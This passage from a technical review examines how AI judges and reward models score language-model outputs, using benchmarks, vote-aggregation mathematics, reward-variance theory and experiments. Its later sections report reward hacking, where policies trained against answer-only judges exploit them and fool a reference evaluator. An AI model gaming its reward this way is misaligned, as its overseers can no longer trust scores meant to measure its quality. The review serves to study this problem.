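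Ying and colleagues report 81.8% for reward models that reason and 52.7% for scalar ones. But 81.8% is one model's score in one language, while 52.7% is an average over four models and two languages. The full results look less dramatic:

| Reward model | Reasons first? | English (%) | Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5 | 62.6 |
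| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8 | 51.2 |

The three reasoning models score 64.6% when averaged the same way as the scalar models, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 12. In English, one of the two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models scores 25 points higher than the other. Both reason, so reasoning can't explain that difference. Their starting models and training are more likely causes.

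The scalar average may also be too low because it includes AceMath, a reward model for maths that predictably does poorly on fiction. AceMath's English scores also match Skywork-Gemma's exactly in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error in the results. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. Although the medians are closer (962 and 792), a judge that favours longer texts would still have some advantage.

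General-purpose models with no training as reward models averaged 53.9%, and reasoning did not obviously help them. OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort, scored 48.1% in English, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% without extended reasoning. Across 14 models, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning and accuracy. However, they counted DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as standard models, though both reason at length, so this result is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

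The two benchmarks therefore conflict less than they seem to from their headline numbers. Only LitBench compares reasoning and non-reasoning judges trained on the same preferences, and the reasoning judges did worse. WritingPreferenceBench shows that one reasoning judge does well, but not why. The thinking judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* developed its own reasoning through reinforcement learning, and it still did worse than the answer-only judge it was compared with on both kinds of chat, though a judge trained this way might do better than one that copies GPT-4.1's reasoning.

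### Expert writing

Reddit voters and hired annotators may not be good judges of an academic paper. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that researchers at Meta tested AI judges against expert authors in September 2026. ("Slop" commonly means fluent but empty AI text.) The researchers took published computer-science papers, cut out a section such as the introduction or conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of roughly the same length. A judge compared the replacement with the original in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge.

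The judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge. Giving the judge a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for each task made this worse: the AI-written section scored higher every time. Meta found that these rubrics tended to reward broad coverage and smooth prose, and to penalise authors for deliberate omissions. A policy trained on such rewards would learn to write smooth prose that covers more and leaves less out.

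These figures assume that the published section is the better one, which is reasonable for papers by experts, but the comparison included no blind human readers to confirm it. The LessWrong post *On Slop* had one blind reader, its author, who ranked human-written text above a model's rewrites in 90% of cases. The AI judge did so in 5%.

Meta's proposed remedy is to change how the rubrics are written. The method, RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics), starts with passages by experts and a model's attempts at the same passages. A model writes rubrics from a set of instructions, and the researchers revise those instructions until the experts' passages score higher than the model's. They then train a policy on the resulting rubrics, look for weaknesses in its improved writing, and revise the instructions again. In a preliminary test with sections from 13 papers, the experts'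 passages initially scored 4.2 points lower than the model's on held-out validation papers. After seven rounds of revision, they scored 2.76 points higher. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents this method as a way to help AI research agents communicate with people.

The policy was Qwen3.5-27B. A larger Qwen model served as the training judge, and GPT-5.6 as the reference evaluator. Scores are on a scale where human writing gets 10:

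| Task | Before training | After training | Blind human choices, trained against untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | not reported | 9.6 | 16 to 2 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 19 to 1 |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | none reported |

On Wikipedia articles, the policy scored well below GPT-5.6's 7.9. According to Novaknown, Meta attributes the gap partly to the limits of the Qwen training judge.

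Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced the work by saying "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". The human evidence is 38 choices, 18 of them made by the researchers about sections of their own papers. The splits of 16 to 2 and 19 to 1 are very unlikely to be chance, so training probably improved the writing. But people compared the trained policy only with its untrained version. The claim that it comes close to expert writing depends on rubrics that Meta revised until expert writing won, and expert writing can win because a rubric rewards quality or because it rewards incidental marks of human authorship. Meta says the rubrics may still be biased towards its model.

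Judges can also be trained directly on expert preferences. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on edits that expert writers had made to AI text, then used the models to pick the best of several revisions. It reports that nine experienced writers agreed with the picks 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when the reward model's scores differed by more than one point.

### Research proposals

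*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

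The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, a single researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart and was strongly confident after discussion. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models, including the newer Claude Opus 5, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

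Fable 5 may be little better than guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will typically score about 5 points above or below 50%. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 were guessing, the best score would be expected to be about 60%.

The effect of judge compute suggests some real ability. When comparing proposals, Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. When scoring them one at a time, it rose from 46% to 58%. It was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both formats, though a 12-point gain is only about 11 pairs.

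Baig and colleagues identified two biases that lower the models' scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, although both the models and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

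A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. Their labels may therefore reflect first impressions more than the judgement they would apply to a project of their own.

Models do much better when a proposal contains a definite mistake. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. A model had to pick the sound version in both presentation orders, which random guessing would achieve about a quarter of the time. Claude Opus 5, which was near chance on TASTE, succeeded on 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs. RewardBench shows a similar contrast between chat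 and maths. A human check suggests that about 14% of the pairs are invalid, so even a perfect judge might score below 100%. When models chose wrongly, they favoured flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional.

### More verdicts from the same judge

Repeated votes average out a judge's randomness, but whether that brings the result closer to human opinion depends on which system the judge favors on average. Suppose people prefer system X to system Y in 60% of comparisons, and a judge prefers X in 45%. With 25 verdicts, the judge's majority would match people's preference for X about 31% of the time. With 100 verdicts, that falls to about 16%.

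Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured how often this happens using 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous systems and vote for the better answer. Five AI judges compared each pair of answers in both orders. Han and Kim had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, but they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results.

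In 23 pairs of systems, one system won at least 60% of the human votes. For each of these pairs, the study drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts and checked whether at least 95% of the samples of each size favoured the same system as the human votes. The table also gives Kendall's τ, which compares a judge's ranking of all nine systems with the human ranking. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

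| Judge | Reasoning setting | Kendall's τ | Pairs (of 23) that never reached 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 0.89 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 0.67 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | off | 0.17 | 16 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to recover the human preference on 22 of the 23 pairs. On eight of those pairs, the human voters needed more. The other three judges failed to recover the human preference on between 26% and 70% of pairs, even with 100 verdicts. A much larger sample might recover it on some of those pairs, where the judge leaned only slightly towards the human preference, but no sample would be large enough where the judge leaned the other way.

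In this experiment, each extra verdict was on a new request. Asking a judge again about the same request would add even less, because it would usually give the same result. When Han and Kim had each judge evaluate about 500 of the comparisons three times, Flash-Lite gave the same result all three times on every comparison, Haiku on 94% of them, and Luna, the least consistent, on 81%.

Adding more judges did not solve the problem either. A majority vote of all five gave a τ of 0.78, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite achieved alone. Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task.

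None of these judges reasoned at length, so the experiment doesn't show whether longer reasoning would have changed their preferences. Han and Kim can't tell whether Luna did badly because of the model itself or because its reasoning was turned off. The human votes also measure only what Arena users like. Larger models may agree less with those votes because they give more weight to correctness than to presentation. Han and Kim mention this possibility but did not test it.

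### Disagreement between people

When a judge disagrees with a human vote, the judge may be wrong, or the voter may have unusual taste. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve AI judges compared answers to the same requests. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, that choice matched the user's vote only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a bias, but individual votes are also noisy, which limits how often any judge can agree with them.

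A simple model shows how much this limits a judge's score. Suppose there is an answer that most people prefer, and each person independently picks it with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

because they can both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one. A judge that always knows the popular answer will match one person's label with probability $p$. Solving for $p$ gives the highest score it can expect:

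$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

In TASTE, researchers initially agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. On labels like these, even a perfect judge would score only about 62%, so a model that scored 60% would be close to the limit. For judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, agreement was 68%, which raises the limit to 80%. At the 77% agreement estimated for the final benchmark, the limit is about 87%, so a judge could beat the human figure of 77% by being more consistent than an individual researcher. These limits assume a simple model of raters. Real raters may belong to groups with different tastes, and some pairs are much harder than others.

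Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 53% across all pairs before discussion and 49% after. Agreement rose clearly only for the 65 comparisons in which a researcher had strong confidence in the judgement.

Other kinds of expert label vary in a similar way. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked up 150 news articles and gave differing yes-or-no verdicts on whether a text was slop. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed people the results of a recent machine-learning paper with two possible next steps, one of which the paper's authors had proposed. Ten participants gave 95 answers and chose the authors' proposal 61% of the time. Eight models chose it in both presentation orders on 45% to 67.5% of pairs, a stricter test than the people faced. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models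 consistently chose the other proposal. It is hard to say that those models were wrong, because people were so divided themselves.

Benchmark designers usually remove the pairs that people disagree on. TASTE requires a confident rater and a gap of two points, WritingPreferenceBench requires a majority of annotators, and LitBench requires a clear lead in votes. This makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes the close calls. Close calls remain in training, because many of the responses in a GRPO group will be about equally good. The policy learns from any difference in the judge's scores, even though people would often disagree about which response is better.

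## Why a more accurate judge can be a worse source of rewards

Developers usually choose a training judge by its static accuracy, but the most accurate judge may not train the best policy. Raychev and colleagues saved several versions of one thinking judge during its training. A version with 79.2% static accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Research on scalar reward models had found similar mismatches between accuracy and policy quality since 2024.

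### Early evidence

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, but flipped a different share of the labels for each one. Each model served in turn as the reference evaluator, with the other nine as training judges, which gave 90 combinations. For each, they measured the judge's static accuracy and the policy's improvement as a fraction of its improvement when trained directly on the reference evaluator. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was 0.75 when the judge picked the best of several responses, and 0.61 when it supplied rewards for PPO, the older reinforcement-learning algorithm on which GRPO builds. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, and judges with similar accuracy often produced quite different policies.

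Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human voters instead of a reference evaluator. They had nine popular reward models each choose winners among Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 8,000 prompts. They then trained a copy of Llama on each set of choices with offline DPO and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes. The best policy scored 1216, and the original Llama scored 1178. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original, including the one trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters. The policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter version of the InternLM2 reward model scored 1204, while the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version scored 1173.

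A reward model's accuracy on other votes from Chatbot Arena predicted these scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy in a model's weakest categories was a slightly better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. That may be partly because all nine models came from near the top of RewardBench, where small differences mean little. The training was offline, so no reward model had to judge a changing policy.

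*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to that benchmark, tested both uses of a judge. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results when the judge picked the best of 16 responses. Seventeen of the reward models were then used to train policies by PPO. Very weak judges gave poor results, but judges scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply when the judge and the policy came from different base models, even if the judge had one of the highest scores.

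Picking the best of N responses is easier for a judge than supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, because the policy stays the same and only the order of the scores matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes and the distances between scores matter too.

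### Training changes the responses

Suppose a judge learned from pairs of retirement speeches by an untrained policy, and the warmer speech was nearly always the better one. The judge could learn to prefer warmth and be right almost every time. After a few hundred updates, every speech the policy writes is warm and some are gushing. The unchanged judge still prefers the warmest speeches, which are now the worst, so it is less accurate than before.

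More training data of the same kind doesn't solve this, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let $L_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average loss of a judge with parameters $\theta$ on pairs written by policy $\pi$. With unlimited pairs from the initial policy $\pi_1$, training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_{\pi_1}$. For the current policy $\pi_i$, the best parameters are the $\theta^*$ that minimise $L_{\pi_i}$, so by definition

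$$L_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \geq L_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are typically equal only at the first step of training. This argument assumes that no setting of the judge's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, the judge could fit the old responses without losing accuracy on new ones.

Ackermann and colleagues propose to retrain the judge at intervals on the old pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to write. For a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, the weight is

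$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y^+|x)\,\pi_i(y^-|x)}{\pi_1(y^+|x)\,\pi_1(y^-|x)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the initial one to write each of two speeches, that pair gets a weight of nine. Reweighting needs no new labels, and it produced better policies than standard training did on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. But large weights make the judge depend on a few pairs, and if the initial policy hardly ever wrote a gushing speech, there may be no suitable pairs to reweight.

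Razin and colleagues measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses. They trained five scalar reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using the policy's own responses for between 0% and 100% of the prompts and other models' responses for the rest. A reference evaluator supplied all the labels. The reward model trained only on other models' responses was right on 76.2% of pairs of other models' responses but only 58.7% of pairs of the policy's responses. The one trained only on the policy's responses was right on 63.0% of other models' pairs and 66.0% of the policy's. A benchmark of other models' responses would therefore score the first reward model 13 points higher, although it is less accurate on the responses it would have to judge in training.

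Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from building the test from the policy's own responses. The rank correlation with PPO results rose from 0.61 to 0.65, but the correlation with best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Responses collected before training don't show what the policy will write later. The most informative tests for PPO compared very good responses with middling ones, which is probably the distinction a judge has to make once the policy has improved.

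A judge's scores can also stay reliable as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 policy on these probabilities for 100 steps and compared them with an answer key that the judge never saw. Throughout the run, the judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, with no sign of reward hacking. The run was short and used questions with definite answers, so the result may not hold for speeches or longer training.

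### Separating the responses in a group

A judge also has to distinguish between the responses that the policy actually writes. Razin and colleagues define two separate properties of a judge. Let $r(y)$ be its score for response $y$, and $r_G(y)$ the true quality. *Accuracy* is the probability that the judge orders a pair correctly:

$$\text{acc} = P\big[\text{sign}(r(y) - r(y')) = \text{sign}(r_G(y) - r_G(y'))\big]$$

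*Reward variance* is the spread of the judge's scores over the policy's own responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two of them:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

A judge can rank every response correctly and still give them all nearly the same score, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are, so it is low for such a judge.

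The policy learns slowly when the reward variance is low. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Reducing the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that misranks almost every pair of responses. The inaccurate judge can train the policy faster by scoring one very good response far above the rest, even if it ranks the rest badly.

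To test this, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of the five reward models. They also trained it with the reference evaluator and with a version of that evaluator that ranked answers the same way but gave them scores closer together. All scores were on the same overall scale.

| Training judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses for 100% of prompts | 0.630 | 66.0 |
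| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 |
| Reference evaluator | 0.256 | 100 |
| Reference evaluator with less separation | 0.111 | 100 |

The last judge in the table improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate judges. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the reference score faster than training on the reference evaluator. After one pass, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy (measured on both the policy's and other models' responses) had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six judges, excluding the reference evaluator. The researchers built one of the six to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative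 correlation may not hold more generally. With longer training, the gains from imperfect judges levelled off sooner and could reverse.

High reward variance does not help if the reward model is inaccurate. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. The scores it gave also rose the most during training, but the policies' true quality did not rise to match. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

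Variance has a somewhat different effect in GRPO. Razin and colleagues mainly used RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the spread of the scores. GRPO does, so scores of 5.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1 produce the same advantages as scores of 5, 6, 6 and 7. Dividing by the spread corrects for a judge that compresses its scores, but not for one that gives every response the same score. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set all the advantages to zero in that case.

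Here is a made-up case. A coarse judge gives poor speeches a 2, decent speeches a 6 and outstanding ones a 9. On a benchmark that pairs poor speeches with decent ones, it is right every time. An erratic judge uses the whole scale but gets a quarter of the benchmark wrong. Now a policy that no longer writes poor speeches produces these four:

| True quality | Coarse judge's score | Advantage | Erratic judge's score | Advantage |
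|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −1.18 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | +0.17 |
| 6.0 | 6 | 0 | 5 | −0.51 |
| 7.0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | +1.52 |

The coarse judge's rewards have zero variance, so the policy learns nothing from this group. The erratic judge puts the two middle speeches in the wrong order, but it pushes the policy strongly towards the best speech and away from the worst.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the eight answers were all right or all wrong in 57% of groups, and the policy learned almost nothing from those groups. This is one reason a better judge only partly led to a better policy. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update is strongest when half the answers in a group are right. The positive advantages in a group of eight add up to 4 if four answers are right, 2.6 if only one is, and 0 if none are.

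Ties can also become more common during training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) used a pairwise judge to train an AI agent to handle tools safely. The share of tied pairs rose from about 50% to about 75% by step 50, leaving fewer comparisons to learn from. The policy was probably behaving more consistently by then, which doesn't necessarily mean it was behaving well.

Rubrics, which grade a response against a list of criteria, have a related problem. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found that only about 9% to 20% of the variation in rubric scores on medical and science questions was between answers to the same question. The rest was between questions, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean score of the answers to each question. The paper's proposed alternative, which uses statistical methods from exam design, increased the useful share by a factor of 1.2 to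 2.2.

### What repeated votes can't fix

Repeated votes can break ties, but a judge's consistent mistakes remain, and training can make them more common. Consider two judges that are each right 70% of the time. Judge A has a 70% chance of being right on every pair. Judge B has an 80% chance on four fifths of the pairs and a 30% chance on the rest, which also averages 70%. If each vote on a pair is independent and right with probability $p$, a majority of five votes is right with probability

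$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} p^j (1-p)^{5-j}$$

This gives 83.7% for judge A. For judge B, it gives 94.2% on the easy pairs but only 16.3% on the hard ones, for an average of 78.6%. Suppose training changes the policy's responses so that 60% of the pairs are hard. A shift toward hard pairs is plausible because the policy learns to write whatever the judge overrates.

| Votes | Judge A (%) | Judge B, 20% hard pairs (%) | Judge B, 60% hard pairs (%) |
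|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 78.6 | 47.5 |
| 13 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 43.5 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 80.0 | 40.0 |

These judges score the same on a benchmark with one vote per pair. With more votes, judge A's accuracy approaches 100%, while judge B's briefly rises above 80% and then falls back to it, because judge B eventually gets every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong. After the shift, judge B is no more accurate than a coin toss with one vote, and extra votes make it less accurate.

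Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) analysed this pattern in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* They studied models that answer questions by majority vote, and the same mathematics applies to a judge choosing between two responses. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the questions are easy, with a chance $p_1$ above one half of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with a chance $p_2$ below one half, accuracy can rise and then fall. In that case, the best number of votes is approximately

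$$K^* = \frac{2\,\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\left(\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}$$

For judge B before the shift, this is about 13. Chen and colleagues also saw accuracy rise and then fall when they took votes among GPT-3.5's answers to high-school physics questions.

Real judges can repeat their errors much more than judge B does. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same judge several times and calculated how strongly its errors on a given pair were correlated. The correlation is 0 if every vote errs independently and 1 if the judge always repeats its vote. It would be 0 for judge A and 0.19 for judge B. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for judges from the Chinese company MiniMax. The smallest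 Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. When formulas that assume independent votes were used to predict the accuracy of combined votes like these, they were off by a median of 7.8 points. Allowing for the correlation reduced that to 0.8. Errors this repetitive would also explain why DeepSeek-GRM gained so little when it went from 8 votes to 32.

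Using different models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that the best single judge beat a panel of nine, because the weaker judges' errors were too similar to cancel out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which Jev, a cheaper judge model, was most confidently wrong. Language models judging the same cases repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The cases were chosen to be extreme, but a policy could exploit cases like these because another judge would be unlikely to catch the error.

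### When more candidates make the result worse

Shared error also matters when extra compute goes into writing more candidates for the judge to choose from. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a model of this process that is simple enough to solve with equations. An answer is a single number, the policy's answers follow a bell curve, and the true answer is $\mu_T$. The judge has its own idea of the right answer, $\mu_R$, and scores each candidate by how close it comes:

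$$r(y) = -(y - \mu_R)^2$$

The policy draws $k$ candidates, and the system picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{r(y_i)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{r(y_j)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strictly the choice follows the scores. When $T$ is near zero, the system always picks the top-scoring candidate, as in ordinary best-of-N sampling. The error is the average squared distance between the chosen answer and $\mu_T$.

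Suppose that the ideal retirement speech lasts four minutes, while the policy's speeches average three minutes with a standard deviation of one. The judge thinks that the ideal is ten minutes, so at zero temperature it effectively always picks the longest. The average squared error in length is then:

| Speeches to choose from | Error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1.03 |
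| 100 | 2.46 |

The judge helps at first because the policy's speeches are usually too short. With more than five speeches to choose from, the longest is too long more and more often, and with 100 the judge's choice is worse than a speech picked at random. A judge with the correct ideal of four minutes would reduce the error to about 0.02 with 20 speeches. Halder and Pehlevan show that the error for such a judge falls in proportion to $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the number of speeches, so doubling the number of speeches divides the error by four.

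In general, they find that more candidates always help if the judge's idea of the right answer is close enough to the truth. If it is too far off, adding candidates beyond some best number raises the error. The judge must be closer to the truth at lower temperatures, where the choice among candidates is stricter. For a fixed number of candidates, the best temperature is lower for better judges.

The most accurate judge doesn't always give the lowest error. At temperatures above zero, the choice moves the result only part of the way from the policy's average towards the judge's ideal. So if the policy's speeches are too short, a judge with an ideal slightly above four minutes can do better than one with an ideal of exactly four, because its small error offsets the policy's error in the opposite direction.

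Halder and Pehlevan tested the main predictions on school maths problems answered by Llama 3 8B. With a weak general-purpose judge, errors were lowest at a particular number of candidates and a particular temperature, and a more detailed judge prompt lowered that best temperature. With a specialised judge that checks each step of a solution, errors fell almost steadily as the number of candidates grew. They describe the match with the predictions as qualitative, because a written answer isn't a single number and a language model's mistakes may not follow a bell curve.

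## The Meta and Yale experiment: longer judge reasoning and a fooled reference evaluator

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained some policies against thinking judges and others against answer-only judges, then scored them all with the same reference evaluator. The policies trained against answer-only judges all ended in reward hacking. Those trained against the better thinking judges had reference scores that were still rising late in training, but when the researchers read these policies' outputs, they found that the reference evaluator had badly misjudged them.

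### How the experiment worked

The reference evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. It read a prompt and a response and scored the response from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used it to label a large public collection of responses and trained smaller judges on the labels, following the design that Gao and colleagues introduced for scalar reward models. These training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

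An answer-only judge learned to output the evaluator's mark directly. A thinking judge first learned, by distillation on about 164,000 examples, to imitate the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote before giving each mark. It was then trained with GRPO and rewarded when its mark matched the evaluator's.

The policy's reward was the judge's probability-weighted mark, so a judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 returns 7.4.

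Liu and colleagues started with the developers' instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and trained each policy by GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the reference evaluator scored the policy's responses to a separate set of test prompts.

To measure static accuracy, Liu and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters:

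$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The paper reports agreement between the judge and the evaluator as $100(1 - D_o/D_e)$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement between their marks and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A score of 0 is chance-level agreement, and 100 is perfect agreement. A score of 90 means that the two disagreed a tenth as much as they would have by chance, not that they gave the same mark nine times out of ten.

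Training on the evaluator's labels raised this figure for Qwen3-14B in answer-only mode from 41.7 to 87.8.

### Answer-only judges

Most policies trained against answer-only judges eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from the judge that trained them. But the reference evaluator's scores rose to a peak and then fell, and by the end of training all of these policies were hacking the reward severely, whatever the size of the judge.

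A larger judge generally delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak, as the 2022 results for scalar models would predict. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a related effect in maths, where an answer key shows when a judge is wrong. Within a model family, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get a better policy from the 14-billion-parameter judge than from the smallest one. But the training judge's score keeps climbing past the peak, so a developer without a reference evaluator wouldn't know when to stop.

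A KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, on the Llama policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The policy hacked the reward at every strength, which fits what Gao and colleagues had found.

### Thinking judges

With thinking judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies again earned nearly the maximum reward from the training judge. This time the reference evaluator's scores also kept rising as training continued.

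Reference scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy after enough exploration. A model that is simply learning to write better would probably make its easiest gains early, so the sudden late jump is a reason to look at the outputs.

Two further experiments show that reasoning alone wasn't enough. With the smallest thinking judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, reference scores peaked higher and hacking was less severe than with the answer-only judge of the same size, but the scores still declined as training continued. Liu and colleagues also used the original Qwen3-4B as a thinking judge, without training it on the evaluator's labels. The rewards it gave the policies soon rose, but their reference scores improved only to a limited extent. The trained judge of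 the same size did better because of what it had learned from gpt-oss-120b.

### Longer and shorter reasoning

The model gpt-oss-120b can reason at low, medium or high effort. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a developer sets the level with a keyword in the system prompt, and higher levels produce longer reasoning on average. The thinking judges described so far learned from high-effort reasoning. Liu and colleagues also had the evaluator write reasoning at low and medium effort, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set.

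| Effort of the imitated reasoning | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement with the evaluator | Policies, according to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | More severe reward hacking |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Stronger, especially from Qwen2.5 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 | Strongest on average |

Forty-three tokens is a sentence or two, hardly more than an answer-only judge writes. Policies trained against this judge reached high training rewards soonest, which was a bad sign here because exploiting the judge was the quickest way to a high reward. Going from low to medium effort took 4.6 times as many tokens and raised agreement by 6.1 points, while going from medium to high took 4.9 times as many and raised it by only 3.4 points.

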